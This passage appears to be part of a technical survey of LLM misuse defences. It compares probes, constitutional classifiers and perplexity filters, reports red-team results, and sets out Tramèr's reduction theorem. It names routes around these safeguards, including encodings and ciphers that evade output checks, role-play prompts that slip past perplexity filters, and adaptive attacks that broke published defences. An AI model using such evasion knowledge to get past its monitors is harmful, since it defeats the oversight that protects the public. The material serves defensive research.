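Perplexity filters with short windows often raise an alarm over one odd token. Averaging the classifier's token scores prevents this. Suppose one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −2 each. The odd token alone would give an estimated probability of harm above 99.9 percent, but the average of all sixteen scores, −1.375, gives about 20 percent. Cunningham and colleagues used this 16-token average in training and a running average in deployment.

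The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. The researchers estimate that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Paid attackers tested four designs. The table shows the number of "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that drew answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

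| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system was under attack for an estimated 1,736 hours, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system uses roughly 1 percent of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

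The savings are clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. If the first and last designs were equally vulnerable per query, chance would produce a difference at least this favorable to the last one about 15 percent of the time. The rewards and questions also changed between tests.

The conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* presents the two-stage design, without the probe, as its main system and reports that no attack got comparably detailed answers to all eight questions. However, a footnote in the full paper reports that experts outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for this design, using automated tools and substantial effort.

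The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of real traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05 percent of all traffic, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe flagged. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have turned away almost as large a share of users as Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter did.

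A model can also review a conversation after answering. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026), Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response. At a 1 percent false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both missed. The assessment comes too late to block the response it reviews, but Anthropic has used this method since June 2026 to find misuse that other methods missed.

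### When harmless and harmful requests mean the same thing

Classifiers that judge meaning can also burden ordinary users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier reduced these diversions by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The system still diverts professional questions in fields such as virology and toxicology.

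The cybersecurity classifier has the same problem. After researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, Anthropic retrained the classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new version blocks that jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99 percent figure is for an attack the developers already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a new one.

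Better language understanding can't solve this completely. A security consultant with permission to test a company's network and a criminal who wants to break into it may send the same request. The statistical limits on detectors apply to meaning as well as to perplexity, so no classifier that sees only the request can tell these two people apart. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorization. Judging the request therefore requires evidence from outside the text, much as email filters use the sender's reputation.

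Classifiers also have to be running and connected correctly. During attacks on the prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output check had flagged an answer, which briefly made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off during 133 million exchanges with contractors.

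### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack and giving the right answer despite it are closely related tasks when attackers can make only limited changes to an input. This holds even though detection seems easier, since a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can either label an input or reject it as suspicious. Such a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ for an input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never rejects and stays correct for every alteration within $\epsilon/2$:

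1. Run the detector on the altered input $\hat x$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search for any input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives to $x'$.

The search always succeeds because the original $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different input first, but

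$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon$$

The detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ and didn't reject $x'$, so the label it gives $x'$ must be correct. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

The proof requires a distance measure under which a direct route is never longer than a detour, and a limit on how far the attacker can move. The constructed classifier is also usually too slow to use, because the search in the second step can be enormous. Tramèr argues that it is still informative, because it needs no extra training data and researchers know of no way to make classifiers more robust just by giving them more computing time.

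The theorem can therefore be used to check whether a detector's results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors for altered images, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75 percent at a distance of 2.9, which implied that a slow classifier could reach 75 percent at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30 percent at that distance.

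Tramèr's main explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and concluded that the properties people thought were intrinsic to attacks were not.

The theorem applies only partly to text filters. The number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens is a true distance, so the theorem covers an attacker who may add up to 20 tokens to a request. If a detector handled every such change, there would also be a slow classifier that stayed correct despite any 10 changes. But 20 tokens can also turn a harmful request into a harmless one, which makes the original label wrong. Someone who writes a role-play from scratch isn't making a small change to any particular prompt, so the theorem sets no limit on detecting it.

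Tests on language models support the same conclusion. Adaptive attackers fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), defeated a learned guard model in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), and got past two companies' deployed safeguards in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026).

### Whether to keep surface statistics as a layer

If every defense can fail, it makes sense to combine several. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that evading several independent detectors at once is harder than evading a stronger version of one.

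The benefit of combining detectors depends on whether they miss different attacks. Suppose a safety classifier misses 5 percent of attacks and a perplexity filter misses 10 percent of gibberish strings. If the errors are independent, only 0.5 percent of gibberish attacks get past both. But the perplexity filter misses nearly all role-play attacks, so about 5 percent of those still get through.

Surface statistics still have some uses. Many attackers copy old attacks, and a perplexity filter can stop copied gibberish even after they change a few characters. A filter can also increase the computation needed to find new attacks by automated search. And some unusual text may confuse a classifier that judges meaning. In Anthropic's public demo, ciphers and other encodings were among the most successful ways around the output check, and Zychlinski and Kainan's count of characters per token detects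 this kind of text. Anthropic's tests didn't include such a check, so they don't show how much it would help.

Low cost used to be another strong argument for perplexity filters, but it has weakened. A company that runs its own model can use a linear probe, which is also nearly free and is trained on examples of harm. Customers without access to a model's internal computations can't use a probe, but they could use the smaller HaloGuard classifier. It has 0.8 billion parameters, about half as many as the largest version of GPT-2, so it may cost no more to run than some perplexity filters.

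One argument against keeping the filter is that it can give false assurance, because a log of blocked gibberish doesn't show how many fluent attacks got through. The filter also causes problems for people who send code, make spelling mistakes or write in Finnish. A biology classifier causes problems for biologists too, but their questions are at least somewhat related to the danger it is meant to prevent.

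These objections matter more if the filter blocks the prompts it flags than if it sends them to a classifier. Suppose a classifier wrongly refuses 500 of every million harmless prompts, and an operator adds a perplexity filter that wrongly flags 10,000. Blocking the flagged prompts would raise wrongful refusals to about 10,500. Sending them to the classifier for a closer look would add at most 10,000 checks per million prompts and probably few refusals.

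A third option is to let prompts with ordinary scores skip the classifier, as in Alshaalan and Rodrigues's gating experiment. This saves the most computation, but many fluent attacks could skip the classifier too. A surface statistic can be a reasonable ground for suspecting a prompt, but it is poor evidence that a prompt is safe. Anthropic's probe also lets most traffic skip the compute-heavy classifier, but its developers trained it to recognize harm, so a low score from it is better evidence of safety.

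Sending flagged prompts to a second check also reveals less to attackers than blocking them, since the user may not notice that the filter reacted. But secrecy has drawbacks for users. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology for hiding one set of Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reasoned that visible safeguards must be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It later called this the wrong tradeoff and began telling users whenever a safeguard diverted their request.

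An operator can test whether a perplexity filter is worth keeping by running it beside the classifier for a while, without letting it block anything, and counting how many real attacks and how many harmless users only the filter flagged. A high detection rate on old GCG strings doesn't provide either count, because the classifier may catch those strings too.
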